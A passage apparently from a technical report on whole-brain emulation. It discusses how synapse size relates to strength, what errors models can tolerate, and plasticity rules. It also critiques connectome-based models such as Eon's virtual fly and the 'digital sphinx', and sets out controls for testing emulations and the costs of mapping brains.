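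Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, directly compared the size of synapses with their strength. In slices of mouse brain, they put electrodes into pairs of connected pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. They activated one cell, recorded the response in the other, and filled both with dye. They used a light microscope to mark every point where the two cells might touch, then an electron microscope to find and measure the real synapses among those points. They found that strength rose in proportion to size. Gregor Schuhknecht, a member of the team, suggests in the University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* that researchers could use this relationship to simulate how signals flow through cortical wiring diagrams.

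The synapses had at least 2.7 release sites each on average. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* reports that earlier recordings from rat cortex had suggested one site per synapse. It also describes a study of rat cortex by Markram and colleagues in which connection strength varied 20-fold but depended only weakly on the number of synapses. Their simulations suggested that the variation came mainly from differences in release probability. However, the dye hid the details of the synapses, so differences in size may also have contributed. Modellers of the cortex should therefore measure the size of each synapse as well as counting synapses.

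Counting synapses seems to work better in flies. Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona (2022), in *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*, measured 540 synaptic contacts in a fly larva, which made up 80 connections between pairs of neurons. Single contacts varied about tenfold in area, but the number of contacts in a connection predicted their total area with an R² of 0.905. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because adding contacts nearly always increases the total area. More usefully, the average contact was about the same size in all four types of connection they studied, two excitatory and two inhibitory.

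If the areas follow the skewed distribution usual for synapses, a tenfold range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 80% of the mean. The typical error in estimating a connection's total area from its number of contacts would then be about 56% for a connection with two contacts, but only 15% for one with 30. Barnes and colleagues also measured area, not voltage, and relied on the results from mouse cortex to relate the two.

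The same voltage per synapse may not suit neurons of different sizes. As a fly larva grows, the number of synapses in a connection rises about fivefold, but each partner supplies the same share of a neuron's input, and the behaviour these neurons control doesn't change. A model that kept the voltage per synapse constant would make the older larva's neurons respond five times as strongly. Barnes and colleagues therefore note that the share of a neuron's input may be a better measure than the raw synapse count for comparing cell types or stages of development.

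### How precisely brains set a synapse's size

Some neurons make two synapses onto the same dendrite of another cell. If experience sets the strength of synapses, these two should end up similarly strong, because they share a dendrite and receive the same spikes. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for such pairs in a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres. They found ten pairs and added seven from two other rats.

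Two spines on the same dendrite that were contacted by the same axon had nearly the same volume. The median coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.083, so a typical pair differed by about 12%. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the CV was 0.39, and the spines were no more alike than spines chosen at random.

The largest spines were about 60 times the size of the smallest. To estimate how many sizes could be told apart in this range, the researchers assumed that sizes vary by 8.3% around each average and spaced the averages so that an ideal observer could assign a spine to the correct side of a boundary 69% of the time. This gives

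N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

where 1.015 comes from the 69% criterion. Choosing one of 26 possibilities takes log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits of information. The calculation doesn't imply that spines come in 26 fixed sizes. A stricter criterion of 76% gives 23.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the hippocampal block by sorting spines into non-overlapping bins. They found 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4, and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits of information per synapse. Their median CV was 0.12, but it came from only ten pairs, so the precision is rather uncertain. Putting that CV into the 2015 formula would reduce the 26 sizes to about 19, but the new analysis also included a wider range of spines, the largest 163 times the size of the smallest.

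Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, estimated a lower figure of 5 to 11 distinguishable states for spine volume and area. They collected published measurements from several mammals and brain regions, and calculated the information from the spread of sizes and an assumed level of molecular noise. The estimates differ largely because the methods assume different amounts of random variation around a given size.

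On any of these estimates, microscopes measure spine size precisely enough. When two people in Bartol's team each measured the spines twice, the median error was about 1%, well below the natural difference between paired synapses. Converting size to strength adds much more error. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* assumes, based on anatomical measurements, a correlation of 0.88 between spine volume and the current a synapse can pass. Volume would then explain 77% (0.88²) of the variation in that current, leaving 23% unexplained before counting any differences in release probability.

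### Two sizes or a continuous range

If synapses had only two strengths, an emulator would need just one bit from each and could treat the remaining variation in size as noise. Most studies of the cortex have found a single continuous distribution of synapse sizes. But Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, found signs of two groups among 1,960 synapses of one type, those between pyramidal cells in the upper layers of a mouse's visual cortex. Two overlapping distributions fitted the sizes better than one, and the typical spine in the larger group had about 4.5 times the volume of one in the smaller.

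The best evidence comes from 160 pairs of neurons joined by exactly two synapses. The two synapses usually belonged to the same size group, even when far apart on different branches. Within a group, however, the size of one synapse gave almost no information about the size of the other. Shared activity may therefore determine which group a synapse belongs to, while the rest of the variation may come from random fluctuations or from events near each synapse.

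This is hard to reconcile with the closely matched pairs in the hippocampus. Those pairs were within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite, whereas the cortical ones were typically 46 micrometres apart, so local conditions may explain some of the hippocampal match. The brain regions and species also differ. The case for two groups is tentative. A distribution with two peaks fitted the paired synapses only slightly better than one with a single peak (p = 0.04), and the pattern disappeared when the researchers included all excitatory synapses onto the same cells. Dorkenwald and colleagues think this happens because other cell types have different size distributions. Until someone settles the question, copying the measured sizes is safer than rounding them to two values.

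### Variation between signals, days and animals

A synapse's response varies from one spike to the next mainly because vesicle release is random. An emulator can draw each response at random, provided that the average and the spread are right, and doesn't need to reproduce which particular spikes fail to trigger release. Leaving the randomness out is riskier, because a neuron whose average input stays just below its threshold would never fire in a noiseless model but would fire now and then in a brain. Bartol and colleagues also suggest that the randomness could be useful, for example by making the brain less likely to learn accidental details of its experience.

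Some of the variation between signals depends on the timing of spikes rather than on chance, so a model has to reproduce it. During a burst of spikes, some synapses weaken as they run short of vesicles, and others briefly strengthen. A synapse's size may not reveal this short-term plasticity. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike output* found no significant correlation between a connection's average strength and its short-term plasticity. All ten connections stronger than 2 mV weakened at a second pulse, but weaker connections could either weaken or strengthen.

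Synapses also change from day to day. According to Karbowski and Urban, small spines can vanish within days, while large ones can last for months or years. *The Stability of Glutamatergic Synapses Is Independent of Activity Level* reports that, between two imaging sessions 24 hours apart, the synapses that disappeared and those that formed were both smaller than the ones that lasted. Some of the change is unrelated to learning, because spines continue to fluctuate when drugs block the neurons' activity.

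An emulator could represent these spontaneous fluctuations with random noise, or ignore them in a simulation that lasts only minutes. But an emulation of a particular brain must copy which synapses are strong and which are weak. Karbowski and Urban report that the distribution of spine sizes in the human hippocampus stays almost the same from age 2 to 71, although individual spines come and go. Shuffling the sizes among the synapses would also preserve that distribution, but it would erase whatever the brain had stored in the pattern of strong and weak connections.

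Even genetically identical worms differ in their wiring. *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit* reports that the left and right copies of a neuron can also have different connections within one animal. An emulation of a typical brain can ignore which animal has which differences, or replace them with random draws from the right distribution. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* similarly draws the strength of each synaptic connection at random from a distribution fitted to recordings of that connection type. An emulation of a particular animal has to copy that animal's differences. The fly compass models failed on another fly's wiring, which suggests that even an emulation of a typical brain needs neuron properties and wiring that suit each other.

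### Whether noisy brains tolerate measurement errors

Synapses are so unreliable that a brain could hardly work if it needed each one to be exact. Supporters of emulation can therefore argue that a model will also tolerate errors in its synaptic weights, as long as those errors are no larger than the brain's own noise.

Averaging supports this argument. Suppose a neuron sums N equally strong inputs, and a modeller's estimates of their strengths have independent errors whose standard deviation is a fraction σ of the true strength. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the error in the total is a fraction σ/√N of the true total. If every estimate is too low by the same fraction, the total is too low by that fraction as well, however many inputs there are.

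| Active synapses | Error in the total from independent errors of 30% | Error in the total from a shared bias of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

Suppose that a neuron needs a rise of 19 mV to fire, and that 100 synapses each contribute 0.2 mV, for a total of 20 mV. If a model's estimates of synapse strength had independent errors of 30%, the total would typically be off by about 0.6 mV, and about 95% of such neurons would still fire in the model. If the model instead underestimated every synapse by 10%, the total would fall to 18 mV and none of these neurons would fire.

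Errors in individual synapse strengths average out less when a few inputs dominate. *The Influence of Synaptic Weight Distribution on Neuronal Population Dynamics* compares a population in which every synapse has a strength of 1 mV with one in which 96.6% have a strength of 0.5 mV and 3.4% have a strength of 15 mV. The average input is the same, but the neurons fire at 19.6 spikes per second in the first population and 28.7 in the second. If each strength had an independent error of 30%, the total for 1,000 synapses would have an error of 0.9% with the equal strengths and 2.7% with the uneven ones, the same error as for about 125 equal synapses.

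Errors also matter more when excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. If 500 excitatory synapses add 100 mV and 450 inhibitory ones subtract 90 mV, the net input is 10 mV. Independent errors of 30% in each synapse's strength would shift the estimate by about 1.8 mV, or 18%. Underestimating all the inhibition by 10% would raise the estimate to 19 mV, almost twice the true value.

The comparison with the brain's own noise is also weak because a synapse's random failures average out over many spikes, while a wrong weight in a model causes an error in the same direction every time. The synapse with three release sites has a CV of about 0.71 for single spikes. Over 100 spikes, the CV of its average response falls to 0.07, but a 71% error in the weight would remain 71%.

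A fairer standard is how precisely the brain maintains a synapse's average strength. The matched pairs in the hippocampus suggest a precision of about 8%. Bartol and colleagues calculate that, because release is random, a synapse would have to average over at least 145 spikes to achieve this if its release probability is 0.5, and about 1,300 if it is 0.1. At one spike per second, that takes about 2 to 22 minutes. But synapses within each of Dorkenwald's two groups typically differ from the group's average by a factor of about 1.7. If most of this variation is spontaneous drift, cortical circuits tolerate lasting errors much larger than 8%.

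Evidence about natural drift reveals little about biases, and connectomes contain several possible ones. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* sets every connection with fewer than five synapses to zero, because proofreaders did not check those connections. This removes some false connections but also some real weak ones, so it always reduces a neuron's number of inputs. Converting size to strength can also introduce a bias. According to *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*, calcium levels and temperature affect release probability. If a brain slice in a dish differs from a living brain in either respect, every strength based on recordings from the slice could be wrong in the same direction.

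A shared bias is easier to correct than thousands of separate errors, because a modeller can adjust one constant until the model matches recordings. Circuits also differ in how sensitive they are to a shared bias. The fly feeding model tolerated a 30% change in all its weights, but the trained compass networks lost their accuracy after a 1% change.

### Chaos and the target of an emulation

If the brain is chaotic, even an excellent model will diverge from the original. But the original would not repeat its own activity either, because random vesicle release would soon change it. A reasonable target for an emulation is therefore the distribution of the brain's behaviour. If a fly approaches an odour in 80 of 100 trials, the model should do so about 80 times, but not necessarily in the same trials.

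This answer works for errors in the brain's starting state but not always for errors in its weights. A simple equation shows the difference:

x(t+1) = r × x(t) × (1 − x(t))

With r = 4, the equation is chaotic. Changing the starting value from 0.3 to 0.300001 puts the values of x in a completely different order after about 20 steps, but over a long run x is still above 0.5 about half the time. Reducing r by about 4%, to 3.83, changes which values can occur at all, because x then settles into an endless cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96.

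A brain is very different from this equation, and the daily turnover of synapses suggests that most behaviour isn't so sensitive to small changes in weights. Either way, chaos doesn't justify accepting a model that approaches the odour in only 50 of the 100 trials.

### Why an emulation needs rules for learning

A model with fixed synaptic weights can hold information for a while in its activity, as the fly's compass circuit does. Once that activity ends, the information is lost, and the model will respond to the same situation the same way every time. To learn anything lasting, it needs rules for changing its synapses.

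In many models, a synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A common version is

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first

Δw = −A₋ e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiver fires first

where Δw is the change in weight and Δt is the time between the two spikes. If A₊ is 1% of the weight and τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by 0.6%, and a gap of 40 milliseconds by only 0.14%. The wiring of the mouse visual cortex is consistent with rules that strengthen synapses between neurons that are active together. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports more and larger synapses between neurons that prefer similar visual features. But a connectome shows only the result of learning, and different rules could have produced the same result.

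This formula leaves out many processes that experiments have revealed. Calcium entering a spine triggers lasting changes, and an enzyme called CaMKII adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours. A stronger input to a neighbouring synapse can make a weak change permanent if it arrives within about an hour. In the fly's mushroom body, dopamine determines whether an odour changes a synapse. Plasticity rules also vary between synapses and, according to *Parallel synapses with transmission nonlinearities enhance neuronal classification capacity*, can differ even between synapses made by the same neuron.

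Neurons also adjust their synapses to keep their overall activity within a normal range, a process called homeostatic plasticity. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis*, found that synaptic strengthening and homeostatic plasticity use separate transmission sites within one synapse. If so, an emulation that learns may need more than one number per synapse.

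It also matters whether synapses have only two states or can be adjusted continuously. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* notes that two-state synapses can resist molecular noise better, though they may store less. In any network whose synapse strengths have upper and lower limits, new memories gradually overwrite old ones. A model with the wrong limits or step sizes could therefore lose memories at the wrong rate, even if it started with the right ones.

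Small errors in a learning rule can also accumulate. If a rule makes a synapse 0.1% too strong each time it applies, the synapse will be 2.7 times as strong as it should be after 1,000 applications. Homeostatic plasticity might limit this growth, but only if the model includes it with the correct rules. Nobody has a complete set of plasticity rules for any brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues say their survey of brain emulation offers only a glimpse of plasticity. A model could therefore match the animal's behaviour in a test lasting a few seconds but drift away from it over the following days.

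## How to test whether a model is an emulation

Researchers can test a brain model by checking whether it behaves like the living animal, whether its neurons are active at the same times, and whether the two respond alike when someone switches neurons on or off. An emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour inside the brain, so a good test is one that a model with the wrong causes would fail. Behaviour is the weakest of the three tests because so many wrong models can pass it.

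Three neurons are enough to show the difference. Suppose an animal's neuron C excites neuron A after 10 milliseconds and neuron B after 20. B moves a leg, and A has no effect on B. One model of this animal leaves A out. Another, the chain model, has C excite A and A excite B.

| | Does the leg move 20 ms after C fires? | Does A fire at 10 ms and B at 20 ms? | Does the leg still move without A? |
|---|---|---|---|
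| Animal | yes | yes | yes |
| Model without A | yes | no | yes |
| Chain model | yes | yes | no |

Researchers can't detect either mistake by watching the leg. Recordings reveal the missing neuron but not the incorrect chain, because A fires just before B in the animal too. Researchers can detect the incorrect chain by silencing A or by checking a connectome, which would contain no synapse from A to B. Recordings are therefore better evidence about causes when researchers also know the wiring.

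The perturbations have to be ones that the modeller didn't use to build the model. Someone who already knew the result of a silencing experiment could adjust the model to match it and still have the wrong circuit elsewhere. The neurons in the FlyWire map form about 9.7 billion pairs, so researchers can silence only a tiny sample of the possible combinations and have to judge the model by how well it predicts those results.

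### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Andregg, the chief executive, announced that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly and called it "a real uploaded animal". Two days later, the company explained in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that it had combined existing models.

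The brain is the model of Shiu and colleagues, whose first author now works for Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The two run in a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
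3. Software reads the activity of a few neurons and turns it into commands. Two types of descending neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly, and a third, oDN1, sets its forward speed. Others start grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

NeuroMechFly's controllers, rather than the brain model, work out how to move the legs, having been trained to imitate the walking of real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work, according to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Eon Systems compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict where the car will go without modelling its engine.

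Eon also ran the visual-system model of Lappalainen and colleagues and fed its activity into the brain model. The company called this input "decorative" because it had little influence on the fly's behavior. But the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the neurons that light up beside the fly in the video belong to the visual model.

Eon lists many limits, including known gaps in the brain model, such as learning and hunger. The team also chose by hand how strongly a descending neuron's firing affects, say, the speed of a turn. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups. Steps of 15 milliseconds may be too long for some behaviours. Approaching objects can activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the body cannot yet flee. The company warns against treating the simulated fly as proof that structure alone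 is enough to recover everything a fly does.

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called the video misleading. He argued on X that in a genuine upload, all of the 100,000 or more neurons would have to behave as they do in a real fly doing the same things. Researchers would first need to measure the electrical and molecular dynamics of each type of neuron and synapse, which he expects to take many years, possibly decades.

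The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objects mainly to the test itself. A body with built-in controllers for walking and grooming can turn a badly timed signal into a normal-looking step, which hides the brain model's errors. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. The foundation suggests that even a random generator's output could look like fly behaviour in such a set-up. That is plausible for the leg movements, which come from the controllers, but random commands would rarely bring the fly to its food.

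A few fixed rules could probably make Eon's simulated fly behave much as it does with the connectome. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes replacing the connectome with a script that makes the fly groom when it meets dust, feed when it meets sugar and otherwise walk forward. The essay expects the resulting video to look much the same, and notes that NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown a similar navigation task without any connectome. Nobody has published this comparison for Eon's fly, but the company has given no reason to expect a different result.

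None of this counts against the brain model, which had predicted the effects of switching neurons on and off before it was connected to a body. Closing the loop between brain and body is useful engineering, but it adds almost no evidence that the brain model is right, because the model was already known to trigger some of the behaviours in the video and the controllers supply the rest.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as an upload. When The Verge put the criticism to Eon's chief executive, he replied that there are different levels of upload, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). The critics answer that, by that standard, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload, and so is any model that uses wiring data. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu conceded that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and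 suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd model in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the roundworm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly and trained the combination to walk.

The worm's 302 neurons had graded signals, with connection weights based on synapse counts and signs based on transmitters. The weights and signs stayed fixed during training. The fly's body had 148 sensors that reported the angles of its legs and body and how fast they were changing. The researchers used random projection to send each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons a random mixture of these signals, so a neuron that normally detects a smell might receive a mixture of knee angles.

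An artificial neural network called the decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. Brunton and colleagues trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They rewarded the decoder for matching the joint movements of real walking flies.

The simulated fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between its legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons. The worm's wiring diagram cannot have contained instructions for walking, so they must have come from the training.

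It could do so because the decoder needed only a varied set of signals that kept time with the legs. As the fly stepped, its sensors produced rhythmic signals, and these made the worm's neurons rhythmic too. Suppose that one worm neuron's activity follows sin ωt, where ω sets the pace of the steps, and another's follows cos ωt. A decoder can then produce a rhythm with any timing φ by adding the two in the right proportions:

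sin(ωt + φ) = cos φ × sin ωt + sin φ × cos ωt

A leg that moves half a cycle out of step with the first neuron needs weights of −1 and 0, and a leg a third of a cycle ahead needs −0.5 and 0.87. Real joints don't follow perfect sine waves, but the decoder was a flexible network with many motor neurons as inputs. Engineers use the same method in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network unchanged and train only the decoder that turns its activity into an output.

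Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can match behaviour closely without any biological accuracy. This applies most directly to models in which the interface between brain and body is trained. Such an interface can compensate for an inaccurate brain model, and more training gives it more ways to do so. Eon's fly is a somewhat different case. The Transmitter reports that the company used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon says it chose the links by hand and used controllers that had already learned to walk. In both accounts, the ability to walk lay outside the connectome.

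The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews in August 2026. Its editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more analysis. The paper asserts that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well. The first reviewer wanted the team to show this by replacing the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. The second pointed out that worms crawl with a rhythmic wriggle, so the decoder might have used the worm's real rhythm-making circuits. This is less likely because the fly's own legs supplied a rhythm, but the missing controls would settle the question.

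The third reviewer doubted that the result would extend to every behaviour. A rhythm is easy to produce, but navigating by sight or keeping track of a heading might be much harder with a worm's wiring. The reviewer also asked how the team would have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had not built it to be. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the sensors correctly, the fly would have walked just as well, and they could not have determined from its walking whether the connectome mattered.

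This became a practical problem in September 2026, when programmers began connecting the newly released connectome of the male fly to video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported versions that played Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded most of them did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One simulated fly played Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Its maker said it had been overtrained on a single track, didn't work on others and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or changed the connectome's weights during training, and in both cases the original wiring hardly mattered.

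### Predicting recorded activity

Matching recordings from thousands of neurons is much harder than reproducing how a fly walks. In 2025, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues released ZAPBench, a standard test of how well models predict such recordings. It contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in the brain of one zebrafish larva, recorded with a light microscope while the fish saw several kinds of moving pattern and other visual stimuli. A model receives a stretch of the recording and has to predict every neuron's activity over roughly the next 30 seconds. The researchers kept one kind of stimulus out of the training data to test whether models could predict responses to it.

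The first models did better than simple baselines, such as predicting each neuron's average activity, but left much room for improvement. The baselines matter because some future activity is easy to predict. Calcium indicators fade slowly, so a neuron that glows now will usually still glow a second later. If the correlation between a signal and its own past falls with a time constant of 5 seconds, the current brightness alone explains 67% of the variation one second ahead. It explains less than 2% ten seconds ahead, so a model that predicts well at that range must have learned more than how the indicator fades.

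Even then, the model may have learned nothing about causes. In the three-neuron example, A's activity predicts B's perfectly although A has no effect on B. A forecasting program trained on the two recordings could not distinguish the true explanation from a false one. The ZAPBench team was also mapping the synapses of the same fish, which could help rule out such false explanations.

Researchers have predicted neural activity in mice well enough to call their models digital twins. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial neural network trained on about 15 hours of recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice watching films. The network takes in the film, along with measurements such as the mouse's running speed and pupil size, and predicts each recorded neuron's response. Most of the network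 is a core shared by all the neurons and mice. To model a new mouse, the researchers keep the core and fit only a small readout for each of the mouse's neurons.

Researchers judge such predictions against the best score that the noise in the recordings allows. Suppose that after averaging over repeated showings of a clip, 64% of the variance in a neuron's response comes from the clip and 36% is noise. A perfect model could then reach a correlation of only 0.8, the square root of 0.64, so a model with a correlation of 0.6 has reached 75% of the maximum.

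The digital twins also predicted responses to images unlike their training films, including moving dots and noise patterns. An earlier model passed a harder test of the same kind. In 2019 Walker, Sinz and colleagues used a trained network to design images that should excite particular neurons in a mouse as strongly as possible, then showed the images to the same mouse. They excited the neurons more strongly than the images that textbook accounts of those neurons would suggest.

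These are good tests of how neurons respond to the outside world, but they don't test how the neurons affect one another. In the twin, each neuron's predicted response comes from its own readout of the shared core, so deleting one neuron from the model removes its prediction and leaves the others unchanged. In a living cortex, silencing a neuron can change the activity of many others. The twin cannot represent this, however accurate its predictions are, because its core consists of layers of calculation that don't correspond to cells or synapses. It is a simulation in the strict sense, but it can still be very useful, for example for estimating which images a neuron responds to most strongly without showing the mouse thousands of them.

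### A model of the human brain from scans

A project at Stanford University plans to apply the same approach to humans, using much coarser data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team intends to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, or about 140 hours from each of roughly 100 people, over five years. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers were still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants as of November 2026.

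The team will scan each person in two ways. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which shows where activity occurs to within about a millimetre but not exactly when. Magnetoencephalography measures the magnetic fields of the brain's electrical currents to the millisecond but locates their source poorly. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, people will watch scenes with sound, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced.

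A cubic millimetre of human brain contains more than 60,000 neurons on average, so a vast number of firing patterns would produce the same scan. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model made to match two kinds of brain scan and people's behaviour will show brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's fine detail with recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

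The institute's planned checks are better than those for most of the fly demonstrations. It intends to test the model on experimental conditions left out of training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. The researchers also hope to predict the effects of perturbations. Daniel Yamins, one of the project's scientists, gives the example of finding where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. A causal model should aim to predict such effects, but the project's scans will mostly record unperturbed brains. Without data from brain stimulation, a model could learn that two regions are active together and wrongly predict that stimulating one will activate the other.

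Even a successful model would not be an emulation as researchers in the field use the word, because it would contain no neurons or synapses. By some definitions, it might not be a digital twin either. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a review in which the term applies only to a model of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. According to the review, the accuracy of such a twin depends more on how finely, completely and often researchers can measure the living brain than on how many neurons they simulate.

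### Controls that would justify the word

The easiest control is to shuffle the wiring. If a simulated fly performs as well with its connections scrambled, its performance is no evidence that the connectome contributes anything. Srinivas Turaga, whose laboratory helped build the visual-system model, says in The Transmitter that a random network connected to NeuroMechFly in the same way might also produce a walking fly. Eon could test this by running its own software with a shuffled connectome.

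Researchers have to choose what to shuffle, as well as retune the model for the shuffled wiring. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a test with the real wiring, 0.30 with completely random wiring, and 0.75 with a shuffle that preserves how many synapses each cell type makes onto every other type. The pattern of connections between cell types then accounts for nine-tenths of the advantage over random wiring, and the connections of individual neurons account for only a tenth. This result might show that the cell types matter, but it would be weak evidence for an emulation that depends on an accurate map of every cell.

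A second control swaps in the wiring of another animal. The digital sphinx failed this control by design, since it used a worm's connectome to make a fly walk. An emulation of a particular fly should be tested against the connectome of a different fly. If both connectomes produce the same behaviour, the model may have captured what flies have in common, but the test doesn't show that it has copied a particular fly.

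Silencing neurons tests causes more directly. The modeller should write down the predictions before the experiment and choose neurons for which the model and its rivals make different predictions. In the three-neuron example, silencing C would not help to tell the models apart, because the leg would stop moving in the animal and in both models. Silencing A would have different effects in the animal and the chain model. The model's predictions also have to score better than always predicting "no effect". For the worm, modellers can hold out part of Randi and colleagues' atlas from the training data and check predictions against it, as Creamer's team did.

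The last control is to put the model in situations that nobody prepared it for, with every parameter fixed, including those of the interface. A virtual fly could meet sugar and dust at the same moment, lose a leg, or find food that is both sweet and bitter. A script with three rules would respond to each of these in some way, but there is no particular reason to expect its responses to match those of real flies. The Carboncopies Foundation would also test the model's internal activity when the fly has no task. It asks, for example, whether the compass neurons behave as they do in a living fly, whether the model changes with its internal state, and whether an upload retains the memories of the individual it came from.

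None of these tests requires a perfect match, because living animals also differ from each other. Suppose silencing a certain neuron reduces feeding by 40% on average, and by 25% to 55% in individual flies. An emulation of a typical fly would pass if its feeding fell by 50%, but not if it fell by 5%. An emulation of one particular fly should be compared with that fly on different days, which gives a narrower range if the fly's behaviour is consistent. Researchers would have to run all of these experiments before mapping the fly's brain, and keep some of the results hidden from whoever builds the model.

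## Mapping larger brains: imaging, tracing and cost

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammal's brain, so nobody can run these tests on an emulation of one. The largest samples reconstructed down to single synapses are the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and a piece of human cortex about the same size.

### Two pieces of cortex

The mouse piece came from MICrONS, a $100 million US government project that began in 2016. The team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, in 14 sessions over six days. They then cut the tissue into about 28,000 slices for electron microscopy. Teams working 12-hour shifts finished the cutting and imaging in 12 days, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse* (2025), but the tracing took months.

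The block contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. The block is about 0.2% of a mouse brain by either volume or neuron count. By January 2025, people had proofread the axons of only about 1,700 of its neurons, or 1.4%. The synapse count is therefore much more complete than the record of which neurons the synapses connect.

The human sample came from the temporal cortex of a patient undergoing epilepsy surgery. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published its reconstruction in 2024. The slab is 170 micrometres thick and about 1.05 mm³ in volume, and software found some 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it. The first release included 104 fully proofread neurons, each of which took an expert more than three and a half hours. Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* puts the sample at a millionth of the brain's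 volume. Zanichelli and colleagues give a slightly lower figure of 0.00007%, which implies a large brain.

### Storage and microscope time

Researchers usually say that tracing neurons requires voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, voxels. Each voxel records a shade of grey, which takes one byte for 256 possible shades or two bytes for about 65,000. Published storage estimates often differ by a factor of two because some are based on one byte per voxel and others on two.

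| | Volume | At one byte per voxel | At two bytes per voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of cortex | 1 mm³ | 1 petabyte (a million gigabytes) | 2 petabytes |
| Mouse brain | 420–460 mm³ | 0.42–0.46 exabytes (thousands of petabytes) | 0.84–0.92 exabytes |
| Human brain | 1.0–1.4 million mm³ | 1.0–1.4 zettabytes (thousands of exabytes) | 2.0–2.8 zettabytes |

Resolution affects storage even more than the number of bytes per voxel. A voxel 25 nanometres across has 15.6 times the volume of a 10-nanometre one, so at that resolution a human brain would need only 128 to 180 exabytes at two bytes per voxel. A coarser resolution, or compression, may be why Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* gives a figure of hundreds of exabytes.

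Uncompressed images of one human brain would fill about a seventh of the world's digital storage, which one estimate put at 16 zettabytes for 2025. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe a compression method that shrinks electron-microscope images by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace. That would reduce the images of a mouse brain to about 7 petabytes and those of a human brain to about 20 exabytes. Storage would then be expensive but possible in the largest data centres.

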